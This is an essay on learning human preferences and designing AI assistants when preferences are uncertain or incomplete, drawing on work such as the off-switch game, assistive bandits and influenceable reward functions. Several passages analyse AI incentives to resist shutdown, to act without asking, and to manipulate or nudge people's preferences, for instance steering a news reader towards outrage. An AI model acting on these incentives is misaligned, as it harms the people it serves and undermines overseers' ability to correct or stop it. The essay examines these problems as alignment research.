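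They compare their result to David Hume's point that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is alone. But the claim that Alice prefers the library is about how she is, and it could be true even if she ought to prefer the mine. Still, deciding which of her actions were mistakes often involves a value judgment.

A man sees an advertisement for a watch he had never thought about, and buys it. He may have learned from the advertisement about something he already had reason to like, or it may have manipulated him into buying something he didn't want. A machine could watch him for years without finding an action that only one of these explanations predicts. The difference matters most when the machine writes the advertisements. If it counts whatever people do afterwards as evidence of what they want, it can improve its results by changing people so that they are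 easier to satisfy.

Joe, who takes cake or fruit depending on which is at the front of the counter, raises the same difficulty on a smaller scale. He may prefer fruit but be unable to resist nearby cake, prefer cake but settle for nearby fruit out of laziness, or just like whatever he sees first. Designers who have to choose one of these explanations for a machine to use may well choose the preference for fruit, because they think people should eat it.

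### Uncertain choices reveal more

Under reasonable assumptions, researchers can prove a good deal about which behaviour is informative. Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, found that people reveal more about their preferences when they are unsure of the facts. Nobody would quarantine a traveller whose test had ruled out a disease with certainty, so we learn nothing about someone's preferences from their decision to let that traveller go. If the traveller has symptoms and no test result, we can learn from the decision how they weigh public health against freedom of movement.

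A doctor has to decide whether to treat patients for a heart attack. Let *c* be the harm, in her view, of treating someone who isn't having one, and 1 − *c* the harm of failing to treat someone who is. If the chance of a heart attack is *q*, the average harm is (1 − *q*) × *c* if she treats and *q* × (1 − *c*) if she doesn't, so treating is less harmful whenever *q* is greater than *c*. If she treats every patient whose chance is 20 percent or more and none whose chance is 10 percent or less, *c* must lie between 0.1 and 0.2, which means she considers a missed heart attack between four and nine times as bad as an unnecessary treatment.

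The doctor's decisions about patients near her threshold are the most informative. If patients' chances are spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent, 74 decisions are enough to estimate *c* to within 0.05 with 95 percent confidence. If every case is clear, no number of decisions is enough, because the doctor would act the same way whatever her value of *c*.

The method also works for some doctors who make systematic mistakes. Suppose one of them looks only at blood pressure and heart rate. An observer who knows this can recalculate each patient's chance from those two measurements and find the threshold as before. Laidlaw and Russell show that an observer who doesn't know which measurements the doctor uses can still recover *c* under an extra technical condition, but may need to see many more decisions.

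These results rest on strong assumptions. The observer and, in effect, the doctor know each patient's true chances. The doctor minimizes expected cost and thinks a correct decision is always better than an incorrect one, which rules out a doctor who is trying to harm her patients and failing. Alice's single choice of a first career gives an observer much less evidence than the doctor's decisions do. Alice may also be unsure how much she values quiet, whereas the doctor is unsure only about her patients.

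### Watching someone who is still learning

People often act while they are finding out what they like, as when someone new to a film service tries a bit of everything. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask what a machine can infer from such a person's behaviour, and get very different answers for two kinds of learner.

One kind of person loses less and less per choice on average, compared with always choosing the best option, and this average loss shrinks towards zero. A machine can do almost as well as she does by predicting that her latest choice is her favourite. But it isn't guaranteed to learn anything else about her preferences. If she watches a thriller every night, she may enjoy only thrillers, or she may enjoy every kind of film equally. If the service lost its thrillers, the machine would have no basis for deciding what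 to offer her.

The other kind keeps choosing somewhat at random, following the same sort of formula as Harriet with her seats, while her estimates of how much she likes each option become more accurate. The options she picks less often then also reveal her preferences. Suppose that over a long period she picks thrillers 60 percent of the time, comedies 30 percent and documentaries 10 percent. If the formula's randomness parameter is known to be 1, thrillers are worth ln(0.6/0.3), or about 0.7, more to her than comedies, and comedies are worth ln(0.3/0.1), or about 1.1, more than documentaries. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if she learns quickly enough, the average error in such estimates shrinks towards zero the longer the machine observes her.

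As with the judges who compared outputs, small mistakes help the machine, provided they follow the pattern it assumes. The proof also assumes that her estimates approach a fixed set of true rewards, which is close to Plott's view that practice brings out preferences people already had. If watching thrillers gave her a taste for thrillers, her choices might still settle into the same percentages, and the machine would infer the same numbers. Those numbers would correctly describe her tastes at the end, but she would not have been discovering those tastes.

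### A hidden fact and a missing one

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that a person has a reward function and prove that someone who sees only the person's behaviour can't work out what it is. Their theorem therefore doesn't support the conclusion that nobody has definite preferences. A ship's log may fit equally well with a captain who loved the sea and one who hated it and did his duty, but that doesn't mean the captain had no feelings about the sea.

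To conclude from the theorem that there is no fact about which reward function is right, we would have to assume that only behaviour could make one right. That assumption is too strong. A reward function of 0 fits everybody's behaviour, so there would not even be a fact about whether Alice would rather be a librarian or be tortured.

The theories of preference discussed earlier avoid this conclusion in different ways. On Hausman's theory, two people could behave identically but evaluate things differently. On Thoma's, there is no hidden reward function. On the interpretivist view, an interpretation on which Alice always does the opposite of what she wants is not a serious alternative to sensible ones. Two sensible interpretations could still fit equally well, as may be true of Joe's behaviour with the cake and fruit. But the theorem gives no reason to expect such a tie in Alice's case, because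 it relies on absurd explanations.

Conversely, we can't infer that a person had a definite preference just because a machine found one. All of the learners in this section fit a single reward function, and they will produce one for anybody. In *Human Compatible*, Russell warns of a related danger. If a robot starts out certain that Harriet values a paperclip at between 25 and 75 cents, and she actually values it at 12, the robot will become more and more confident that the answer is 25. If she values it at 12 cents on weekdays and 80 at weekends, no single number is right. Russell's remedy is for the robot never to rule out a logically possible preference.

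Preferences may also be incomplete. Suppose Alice has no ranking of the library job and the mining job, and when pressed she picks each about half the time. A learner will conclude that they are equally good for her. She also takes the mining job with a £1,000 bonus over the same job without it 95 percent of the time, so the learner estimates the bonus's value to her as ln(0.95/0.05), or about 3. It should predict that she will take the mining job with the bonus over the library job 95 percent of the time. If she still picks each of these two about half the time, no single reward function fits all three results under the learner's assumption about her choices. With enough data, a learner that considers only such functions will become confident in one that compromises between the results.

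A learner could do better if its designers had allowed for people with gaps in their preferences. But the same choices would also fit the hypothesis that Alice does rank the two jobs and chooses less reliably when the options differ in many ways at once. To decide between these explanations, the learner would again need an assumption about which kinds of mistake she makes.

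## How an AI assistant can serve people whose preferences are uncertain or incomplete

A machine that has learned what it can from Alice's behaviour will often still be unsure what she wants, and it may have to act anyway. An assistance game models this situation. It has two players, a human and a machine, and both are scored by the human's utility function, which only the human knows at the start. The machine estimates the function from what she does and tries to score well by it. Russell's three principles describe the same arrangement in words.

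In the standard version of the game, the human has a complete utility function and knows what it is. But Alice may have preferences she hasn't discovered yet, or she may have no preference between some of her options. These two cases call for different changes to the game.

### Helping someone who is still learning what she likes

*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) drops the assumption that the human knows her preferences. A multi-armed bandit is a learning problem named after a row of slot machines that pay out at different, unknown rates. The player pulls one arm in each round, so she has to divide her rounds between trying new arms and going back to the one that has paid best. In the assistive version, the human suggests an arm, an AI assistant decides which arm to pull, and the human sees whether it paid. The assistant sees her suggestions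 but never the payouts, just as it can see which dish Harriet orders but not how it tastes to her.

A machine that treats a person's suggestions as settled preferences can keep her from finding out what she would like better. Suppose Harriet knows that café A pleases her half the time. She doesn't know that café B would please her 80 percent of the time, and her first visit there is a disappointment, so she suggests A. A machine that always follows her most frequent suggestion takes her to A. She gets no new evidence about B and keeps suggesting A, and the machine becomes more confident that she prefers it. Chan and colleagues prove that a person and a machine like these can stay stuck on the worse option forever.

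A better assistant would take her to every café now and then, at longer and longer intervals, and otherwise follow her most frequent suggestion. If she usually suggests whichever café has pleased her most so far, the share of visits to the wrong café will shrink towards zero.

Chan and colleagues also simulated the game with four arms and 50 rounds, in which each successful pull earned one point. The table shows how many points the machine's help added or cost for five kinds of learner:

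| How the human learns | Machine knows how she learns | Machine assumes she already knows what she likes |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly repeats what has paid best so far | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Repeats after a win, switches after a loss | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Picks each arm as often as she thinks it is the best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favours arms that might turn out very good | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Follows a nearly optimal plan | −0.71 | −1.50 |

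For four of the five learners, an assistant that wrongly assumed the learner already knew her preferences was worse than no assistant. The fifth learner had little to gain from any assistant, and the simulated assistant was itself slightly imperfect.

The learner who switches arms after every loss does badly alone because she keeps abandoning good ones. But each of her suggestions shows whether the last pull won, so a machine with an accurate model of her rule can work out the odds. With its help, she scored 3.5 points less than she would have by always pulling the best arm, while the best unassisted learner fell short by 3.2. People can therefore be easy to help without being good at choosing. Learners who chose more randomly were generally harder to help, because their suggestions revealed less about what they had learned.

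*Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings* (Koller, Patten and Vincze, 2021) adapts the game to people who avoid risk. The machine can see the rewards, and it uses a model of the person's caution to remove what the paper calls a bias. This is an improvement only if caution is a mistake. If Alice prefers a dependable, fairly good life to a gamble on a splendid one, a machine that corrects for her caution overrules her preference.

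All the humans in Chan's experiments were simulated, and each arm's reward rate was fixed in advance. The learner discovers these rates as Russell might discover that he loves durian. But if repeated visits to café B would give Harriet a taste for it, an assistant that explores on her behalf partly creates the preference it then satisfies. Exploring is also much easier with cafés than with careers. An assistant could arrange for Alice to work for a week in a library and another in a mine, but not for twenty years in each.

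### When a machine should ask first

An assistant can also leave the decision to the person. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, analyse this with a very small assistance game. The machine can carry out its plan at once, switch itself off, or tell the human about the plan and wait. If it waits, she can let it go ahead or switch it off.

Suppose an assistant is deciding whether to accept a job at the mine on Alice's behalf. It estimates that accepting is worth 10 to her with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and that doing nothing is worth 0. Accepting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If Alice knows what she prefers, she will approve the job if it is good for her and reject it if it is bad, so asking her first is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 on average.

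Now suppose she gives the wrong answer with probability *e*. When the plan is good, she approves it with probability 1 − *e*, and when it is bad, she approves it with probability *e*. Asking is then worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 10 × *e* = 6 − 10*e*

This is more than 2 as long as *e* is below 0.4. If the assistant were 90 percent sure that the plan was good, acting would be worth 8 and asking 9 − 10*e*, so asking would be better only if Alice were wrong less than 10 percent of the time. In this example, asking is better exactly when she is less likely to be wrong than the assistant is. An assistant that was completely sure would gain nothing by asking her, and would lose something if she might make a mistake.

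Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove in general that asking a human who makes no mistakes is never worse than acting without asking, and is strictly better if the machine thinks its plan could be either good or bad. But they don't conclude that machines should always defer. In their counterexample, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch.

They also consider people who make more mistakes when less is at stake. On one version of their formula, Alice errs 27 percent of the time when the plan is worth 10 or −10, so asking is worth 3.3, more than acting is worth. If the plan were worth only 1 or −1, she would err about 48 percent of the time. Asking would then be worth about 0.12 and acting 0.2, so the assistant would act without asking. So it would ask her about a job but probably not about the colour of a folder. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of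 the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any beliefs the machine might have and any pattern of human error, because the original formulas are seldom realistic.

### What counts as a mistake

The calculation assumes that the mining job is worth either 10 or −10 to Alice, and that the assistant just doesn't know which. If she has no ranking of the job and its alternative, the 0.6 is not the probability of any fact about her preferences, and her answer cannot be wrong.

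An engineer who still wanted to use the formula could treat her answer as a coin toss and set *e* at 0.5. Asking would then be worth 1 and acting 2, so the assistant should accept the job without consulting her. Assistants built this way would have the most freedom to act without asking when people's preferences are least settled.

Alternatively, the engineer could count whatever Alice says as correct, which makes *e* zero. The 0.6 then becomes the chance that she will say yes, and asking is again worth 6. This protects her right to decide, but it also gives the assistant a reason to persuade her, because talking her into saying yes raises the value of asking from 6 towards 10.

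Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, instead change the model of the human by giving her a set of utility functions. They show that if she has to choose when the functions disagree, she can look error-prone even though she is perfectly rational.

Alice's two functions from the earlier example show why. The quiet function assigns 6 to the library career and 4.8 to the mining career, while the adventure function assigns them 5 and 6. Suppose she chooses by taking a weighted average of the two, giving each about half the weight on most days, though the exact weights vary with her mood. If the weights typically vary by 0.1, she picks the library about two times in three and the mine the rest of the time.

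A machine that assumes she has a single utility function will settle on the average values, 5.5 for the library and 5.4 for the mine, and treat a third of her choices as mistakes. If it is certain of those values, it will value letting her choose at about 5.47, so it will put her in the library without asking, for a supposed gain of 0.03. Benavoli and colleagues prove that deferring to someone who seems error-prone is never the best option for a machine with no uncertainty about that person. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) also finds that uncertainty is necessary for deferring to an error-prone human, and leaves open what happens when the exchange repeats.

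An AI assistant should let a person answer that she can't rank the options, and it should learn several utility functions for her instead of one. Benavoli and colleagues prove that deferring to a rational person is then never "dominated", meaning that no other move is better for her by the relevant utility functions. They consider the usual way of collecting comparisons for language models flawed from the start, because it generally makes people choose one option over the other.

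The theorem protects Alice less than it may seem to. Suppose she already works in the library and the assistant could move her to the mine. If it asks, she keeps the library job unless the mine is better on both functions, so the result is 6 and 5. If it moves her without asking, the result is 4.8 and 6. Neither result is better on both functions, so the theorem allows the assistant either to ask or to move her without asking. Benavoli and colleagues add that a machine in this position remains undecided and takes no action. That rule is sensible but separate from the theorem, and it favours whichever job Alice already has.

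Some kinds of deference don't depend on what Alice prefers. Benavoli and colleagues rank obeying a shutdown command above any amount of value from tasks. A large bonus for obeying would not be enough. If obeying were worth 100 and each task 40, a machine with one task left would obey, but a machine with three left would gain 120 by resisting. With the absolute ranking, Alice can stop the assistant even if she has no idea which career she wants. The method is harder to apply to vaguer rules. A robot with an absolute rule against killing might refuse to fetch coffee by car, because every drive carries some risk of a fatal accident.

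### Building a ranking out of partial preferences

In 2019 Stuart Armstrong, who had proved with Sören Mindermann that behaviour alone cannot reveal preferences, proposed a more ambitious design that would build a utility function from the fragments of preference people do have. The Future of Life Institute's podcast *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) presents it as a kind of inverse reinforcement learning in which people supply the right assumptions and the AI does most of the inferring.

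Armstrong starts with partial preferences, which compare two situations in one respect and ignore the rest, such as "I wish I were rich rather than poor." He places these preferences in a person's mental models, so they are facts about how she thinks and not only about what she does. To find more of them, an AI would ask short hypothetical questions. Armstrong keeps the questions short because a long scenario can lead people to form a new preference.

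The machine then extends each partial preference to cover all possible worlds, weights it by how strongly the person holds it, and adds the results. Meta-preferences, which are preferences about one's own preferences, such as a wish to be more generous, raise or lower the weights of the others. *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"*, a sympathetic response, summarizes the method as sorting the preferences by level and combining them from the top down.

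Suppose Alice's preference for quiet has a weight of 3, her preference for better pay 2, and her preference for adventure 1.5. The library satisfies her preference for quiet and the mine satisfies the other two, so the mine wins by 3.5 to 3. But she also wishes she cared less about money. If that wish halves the weight of pay, the library wins by 3 to 2.5. If it lowers the weight by only a tenth, the mine still wins, by 3.3 to 3.

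The facts about Alice may not settle how much the wish should count, so the designers may have to choose. Armstrong accepts this. He describes the utility function as constructed rather than discovered, and he aims for an adequate result because he doubts that an ideal one exists. He wants a utility function, even though people don't have one, because he expects it to stay stable when a machine modifies itself and to carry over to new situations. He also expects any reasonable synthesis to rule out terrible outcomes, such as ending all human contact because it sometimes causes pain. This is plausible because many partial preferences count against such outcomes. But in Alice's case, two equally reasonable versions of the method recommend different careers.

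Wei Dai objected that the method relies on people's own standards for revising their preferences, and that many people have bad ones. Someone might firmly believe that he should never reconsider what his parents taught him. The method would follow that belief and might make his errors permanent. People's standards also differ, so they would reach different conclusions, and if there are moral truths, those conclusions can't all be right.

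Armstrong replied that in such cases he would give more weight to the ordinary preferences than to the meta-preferences, and that he was working on how to handle meta-preferences that people hold confidently but out of ignorance. He would also defer to a particular theory of morality if someone gave him compelling reasons for it, though he thought this unlikely. His approach reduces the danger, but the designers have to judge which of a person's standards are based on ignorance.

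Dai also doubted that a machine could extend partial preferences to all possible worlds. He values positive conscious experiences, for instance, but has no way to tell whether an arbitrary physical system is having one. Armstrong agreed that standard machine learning could not yet do this.

### Learning first how someone wants to decide

Dai suggested first learning how a person wants to work out her values, and then learning the values themselves. Alice might want a year without pressure, conversations with people who have done both jobs, and no advertising from the mining company. An assistant could do a lot to meet those wishes before she had any view about the careers.

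The design relies less than Armstrong's on preferences Alice already has, because she can have firm views about how to decide without having any about what to decide. But Dai imagined a range of acceptable lives, and Alice may end up with different preferences in different lives. If she comes to prefer the library in 60 percent of them and the mine in the rest, the machine has to choose a rule for combining those preferences or accept that she has no single utility function. As with the versions of the film test, a majority would not show which career she really prefers.

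Dai conceded to Shah that his own wishes about this were probably mistaken. He wanted protection from an AI's arguments only because he did not know how to let an AI argue with him safely, and he might have let it if he had known. Alice's wish for a year without pressure may likewise reflect her present fears more than a considered view. Shah still thought the method might get close enough to produce a very good future.

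### Agreed standards for an assistant

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, reject the idea that all these designs should aim at a person's preferences. They argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values, that values cannot always be weighed on one scale, and that preferences change with time and context. They think learning a reward function suits narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade their values off against each other, but that a general-purpose assistant should meet standards appropriate to its role. They also think everyone with a stake in those standards should help negotiate them.

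Human professions already work partly this way. A good career counsellor has to describe both jobs accurately, ask Alice about things she may have overlooked, take no commission from the mine and leave the decision to her. None of this requires knowing which life she would prefer after watching two films. An AI assistant could meet the same standards even if there were no fact about which career she preferred.

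A defender of preferences could argue that the counsellor should follow these standards rather than others because people want counsellors to follow them, which seems to make preferences fundamental after all. But those preferences are about how counsellors behave, and Alice can have them without ranking whole lives. She can object, for example, to an assistant that takes money from the mine.

Standards leave gaps too, which is the more practical difficulty. For example, even a scrupulous counsellor has to mention one job first. People also disagree about what an assistant is for, since some want one that challenges them and others want one that does as they ask. If they can't agree, the designers will have to choose for them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues present their paper as a broad research agenda, not as a decisive argument for any one of its claims. Benavoli and colleagues, who do aim at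 preferences, mention this criticism and leave the philosophical question open.

The designs differ most when an assistant has to act before Alice has made up her mind. Suppose she has offers from the library and the mine, both of which expire at midnight, and no ranking of the two:

| Design | What it takes to exist already | What it suggests tonight |
|---|---|---|
| Standard assistance game | A complete utility function | Accept the offer with the higher estimated value, or ask her if she seems reliable |
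| Assistance game with incomplete preferences | Several utility functions that may disagree | Ask her, and otherwise leave things as they are |
| Armstrong's synthesis | Partial preferences with weights | Add them up and recommend the winner |
| Dai's two stages | Views about how she wants to decide | Try to get her the time and conditions she wants |
| Agreed standards | Norms for the assistant's role | Remind her of the deadline, explain both offers and let her choose |

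Doing nothing is not neutral here, because both offers will lapse. But an assistant could ask the two employers for another week. Alice may well prefer that to losing both offers, even though she doesn't rank either offer above the other. So an assistant can still learn quite a lot about what to do from a person's incomplete preferences.

### When the assistant settles the question

An assistant that helps Alice decide may also influence what she decides. Suppose its designers score it by how satisfied she is with her career in ten years. If she firmly prefers the library, talking her into the mine would be difficult, and anyone could object that she had wanted something else. If she has no preference, a few well-chosen remarks might be enough to persuade her. Whether she ended up a contented miner or a contented librarian, the designers could claim that the assistant had given her what she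 wanted.

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Micah Carroll, Russell and their colleagues study machines that can change the preferences they serve. They model a person's reward function as part of the situation that the machine's actions affect. They show that methods which assume fixed preferences can reward a machine for influencing people in ways they don't want.

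Suppose Harriet values careful news at 5 a month and outrage at 2. If her news service shows her outrage for a month, she comes to value outrage at 8. A machine that scores each month by her reward function at the time, and plans only one month ahead, will choose careful news. If it plans three months ahead, careful news scores 5 + 5 + 5 = 15 and outrage scores 2 + 8 + 8 = 18, so it will choose outrage and change her tastes.

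Planning over a shorter period removes the incentive in this example, and Carroll and colleagues find that it can partly solve the problem in general. But a machine that plans only a month ahead is poor at helping with anything that takes years, such as a career.

Judging the result by Harriet's original reward function would also protect her from the outrage. But it would count against helping her acquire a taste she would later be glad to have, such as a love of opera. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of defining what a machine should aim for when preferences can change, and conclude that each either encourages undesirable influence or is too cautious.

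Incomplete preferences make this harder. Harriet started with a ranking of careful news and outrage, which an observer could use to judge what the service did to her. If Alice had no ranking of the two careers, the assistant can't have gone against an earlier preference of hers between them.

That doesn't make every kind of influence acceptable. She may have clear views about how she wants an assistant to treat her, and covert pressure would violate those whichever job she took. She might welcome an open argument for the mine but resent a sales pitch disguised as neutral advice. The observer can also ask who gained from the influence, for instance whether the mining company paid for it.

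Armstrong's design faces a version of the same problem. He expected people to reject a utility function presented as their own, simply because a machine was telling them what they wanted. He suggested letting people help construct it, and said that if the function was known to be quite safe, designers might want the AI to nudge people subtly towards accepting it. A commenter replied that people who found out would trust the machine less and rebel more. Another objection applies if Alice's preference was never settled. Successful nudging would make the machine's account of her true, so her later agreement would not be evidence that the account was right before the nudging.

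### Assistants that ask questions

Asking is a less intrusive way to deal with uncertainty, but questions take time and attention, which changes the earlier calculation. If consulting Alice about the mining job reduces her payoff by 1, asking is worth 5 − 10*e* and is better than acting only while *e* is below 0.3. Benavoli and colleagues prove that if messages reduce the payoff, a machine that is certain of someone's preferences will never defer to her, even if she is perfectly rational.

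Language models have often made the opposite mistake and asked too little. *UserBench* (2025), by Cheng Qian and colleagues, tested models on tasks with simulated users who began with vague requests and revealed their preferences gradually. On average, the models' answers matched everything the user wanted only 20 percent of the time. Even the best models uncovered fewer than 30 percent of users' preferences by asking. Models released since mid-2025 may do better.

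Part of the cause may be how people judge replies during training. A judge who sees only the next reply may well prefer a confident answer over a clarifying question, even when the question would lead to a better answer one turn later. Michael Zhang, Bradley Knox and Eunsol Choi (2025) therefore simulated the next turns of a conversation before deciding which reply was better. Training on these judgments led to a 5 percent improvement in a standard measure of how well the final answers covered users' different interpretations.

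*CollabLLM* (2025), by Shirley Wu and colleagues, also rewards a model for the effect of each reply on the rest of the conversation. In a study with 201 people, this training raised satisfaction by 17.6 percent and cut the time they spent by 10.4 percent. That suggests good questions can save people more time than they take. The satisfaction figure is weaker evidence, since people can be satisfied with a result that the assistant talked them into wanting.

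*UserBench* tests whether an assistant can find preferences that the experimenters have written into a simulated user. Such a user knows what she wants and is only slow to say it. But if Alice has no ranking of the two careers, an assistant that keeps asking her to choose will probably get an answer that may depend on which career it mentioned first.

A better test would include some users who have no preference on certain points, and would credit assistants that noticed. Using methods from earlier experiments, an assistant could let Alice answer "I can't rank them", ask whether an extra £1,000 would decide the matter, and later repeat the question with the careers in the other order. If her answer changed with the order, the assistant could tell her so and leave the question open. It would have to use such checks sparingly, because they take up her time and each new question might influence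 her.
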